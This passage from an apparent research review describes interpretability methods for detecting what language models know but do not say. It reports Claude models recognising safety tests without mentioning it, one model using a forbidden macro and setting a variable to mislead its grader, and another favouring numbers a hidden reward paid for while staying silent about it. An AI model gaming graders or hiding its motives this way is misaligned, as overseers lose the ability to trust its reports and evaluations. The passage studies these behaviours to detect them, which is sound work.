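Here $t'$ runs over token $t$ and the tokens after it, and $W_U$ contains the model's output weights for every word. The method is called the Jacobian lens. J-space refers to whatever a combination of a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can express.

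They then split concept vectors into a part inside this space and a remainder. The part inside made up only 6 to 7% of a vector's variance but had most of the influence on what Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported. In one test, the model thought of an item, such as a sport, and the researchers replaced its concept with another from the same category. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they replaced the inside part, and in 5% when they replaced the remainder by an equal amount.

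A probe can use the whole activation, including directions that have little effect on what the model reports, so it can pick up information that the answer omits. Even if those directions hold 93% of the variance, the remaining 7% can carry all the information about a concept, so the 93% doesn't measure how much of that information is unreportable. The method also selects directions by their effect on words, which partly builds in their link to verbal report.

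Asking a question can change which representations a model can report. In another test, the model read a passage about past events. When it only had to predict the next word, it chose one in the past tense, but the word "past" didn't appear among the lens's top results. When the researchers asked when the events took place, "past" did appear while the model was reading the passage. So a model can use a property without mentioning it or having it ready to report, and still report it correctly when asked.

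### Recognising a test without mentioning it

Safety researchers want to know whether a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, looked for this in Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description, and rewarded the pair for making the reconstruction $\hat{h}$ close to the original:

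$$h \;\to\; \text{description} \;\to\; \hat{h}, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$$

Unlike a probe, this method needs no labels for the concept. To check a conversation, the researchers generated descriptions for 50 random tokens of the model's responses, and counted the conversation as test-aware if at least one description referred to an evaluation. This happened in more than 5% of conversations for 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, Opus 4.6 itself never mentioned a test. Two of 50 ordinary coding sessions also counted as test-aware, and both were about designing evaluations.

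The rule is sensitive to small error rates. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, 5% of conversations would count as test-aware. The descriptions also contain many false details, such as a quotation that isn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise against treating the percentages as a measure of how strongly the model believes it is in a test.

A more basic problem is that the prompt often reveals that it is a test. Some descriptions named a coding benchmark whose tasks have a recognisable format. A text-only classifier might recognise that format too, but it couldn't show whether the model had registered the test. To study the model's own state, the researchers rewrote prompts to be more realistic and found equal or lower rates for all eleven evaluations they tried, though several differences were within the noise. They also added or subtracted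 a direction for being in a test, and the rates changed as expected. As with injected concepts, this is weaker evidence about what happens without steering.

The researchers accept that a follow-up question might reveal the same awareness. They prefer the descriptions because a question lets the model draw new conclusions from the whole conversation, and because a deceptive model could lie. The lens gives some independent support. Gurnee and colleagues report that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in its results during safety tests, and that removing those representations sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown.

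### Unspoken reasoning about rewards

Reward hacking means getting a high score in training without doing what the task intended. In one training example, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a programming task without macros. It used one anyway and set a variable to indicate that it hadn't. Descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead the grader, but the model's written output did not mention this. The variable is visible in the code, so the activations mainly add evidence about why the model put it there.

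An experiment with Opus 4.6 tests such an explanation more directly. A user asked for a random odd number, but a formula in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always replied with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd number. Comparing the answers to the two prompts shows that the formula affects the answer, without requiring access to activations.

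Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of the activation at the end of the formula. They turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at that one token. Opus 4.6 then gave odd numbers more often than when a random direction was added. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the model was probably using its representation of the reward when it chose. However, the behaviour changed with small differences in the prompt.

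Researchers have also looked for reward hacking in a model they had trained to exploit known flaws in a reward system and to hide this. The lens returned the words "reward" and "bias". With the description method, automated investigators could identify the cause of the model's behaviour without access to its training data. This test is useful because the researchers knew the right answer, but a motive deliberately trained into a model may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

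### Baselines for a claim of omitted information

Before concluding that a model's answer omits something its activations contain, researchers should compare the probe with:

- the logit margin, with a threshold fitted on separate data, and with the sign reversed if the model has mixed up arbitrary labels
- the model's answers to several wordings of the question, with worked examples and, if the claim is about what the model could say at all, with room to reason
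- a classifier that learns from the model's own margins on several related questions, using the same labels as the probe
- word counts and a strong embedding model, also with the same labels
- visible features of the answer, such as its length and completeness, if the model wrote the answer itself

The comparisons should use the same test examples and report the uncertainty of the difference. Villuri and colleagues count a probe's result as a discovery only if it beats both the margin and the margin corrected for the model's preference for one label.

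If a claim is about a model's unspoken awareness or motives, researchers may have no labels and no single answer to compare with. They then need to measure how often the method gives false alarms on similar conversations without the suspected state, and to ask the model about that state directly.
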